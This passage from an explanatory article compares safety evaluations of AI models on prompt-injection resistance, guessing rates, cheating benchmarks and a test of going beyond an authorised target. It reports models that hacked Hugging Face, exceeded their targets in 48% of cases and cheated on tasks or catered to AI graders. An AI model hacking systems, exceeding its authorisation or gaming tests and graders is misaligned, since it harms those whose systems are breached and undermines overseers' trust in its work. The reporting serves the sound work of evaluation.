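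Robustness and several kinds of reliability can still improve together. GPT-6 Astra resisted prompt injections and hacking jailbreaks better than OpenAI's earlier models. It also guessed much less than GPT-5.6 Sol, whose guessing rate was 92%. After its models hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built another test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the finished product's safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. But too much changed between the two models to tell whether one improvement caused another. OpenAI also based this last test on an accident with its own models, not on customer misuse.

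The next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke the pattern with a guessing rate of 59%, up from 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis may have revised the test between September and November, so the real increase could be smaller.

Rankings of different companies' models on resisting attacks and on avoiding cheating don't fully match either. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon resisted prompt injection best in Gray Swan's tests. Attackers with up to 15 attempts hijacked them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. Yet the seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. A company might therefore choose one model to read strangers' emails and another to tidy its own files.

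Even two tests of cheating can give very different results. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, introduced a test called CheatBench in October. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate on it, at 11%, and the next best model cheated 39% of the time, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Gray Swan measured 4.1% for the same Claude model. The rates depend heavily on which temptations the testers give an agent, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% doesn't predict how often it will cheat in an office.

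Some users of GPT-6.2 Astra have a more basic complaint, that it struggles to work out what they want. The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it has this trouble even though it solves extremely hard problems, and that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader would score highly. He relies on users' comments and his own impressions, which are weaker evidence than a controlled test. But a model can misunderstand a request without cheating or getting a fact wrong, so the cheating and guessing rates wouldn't measure this problem.
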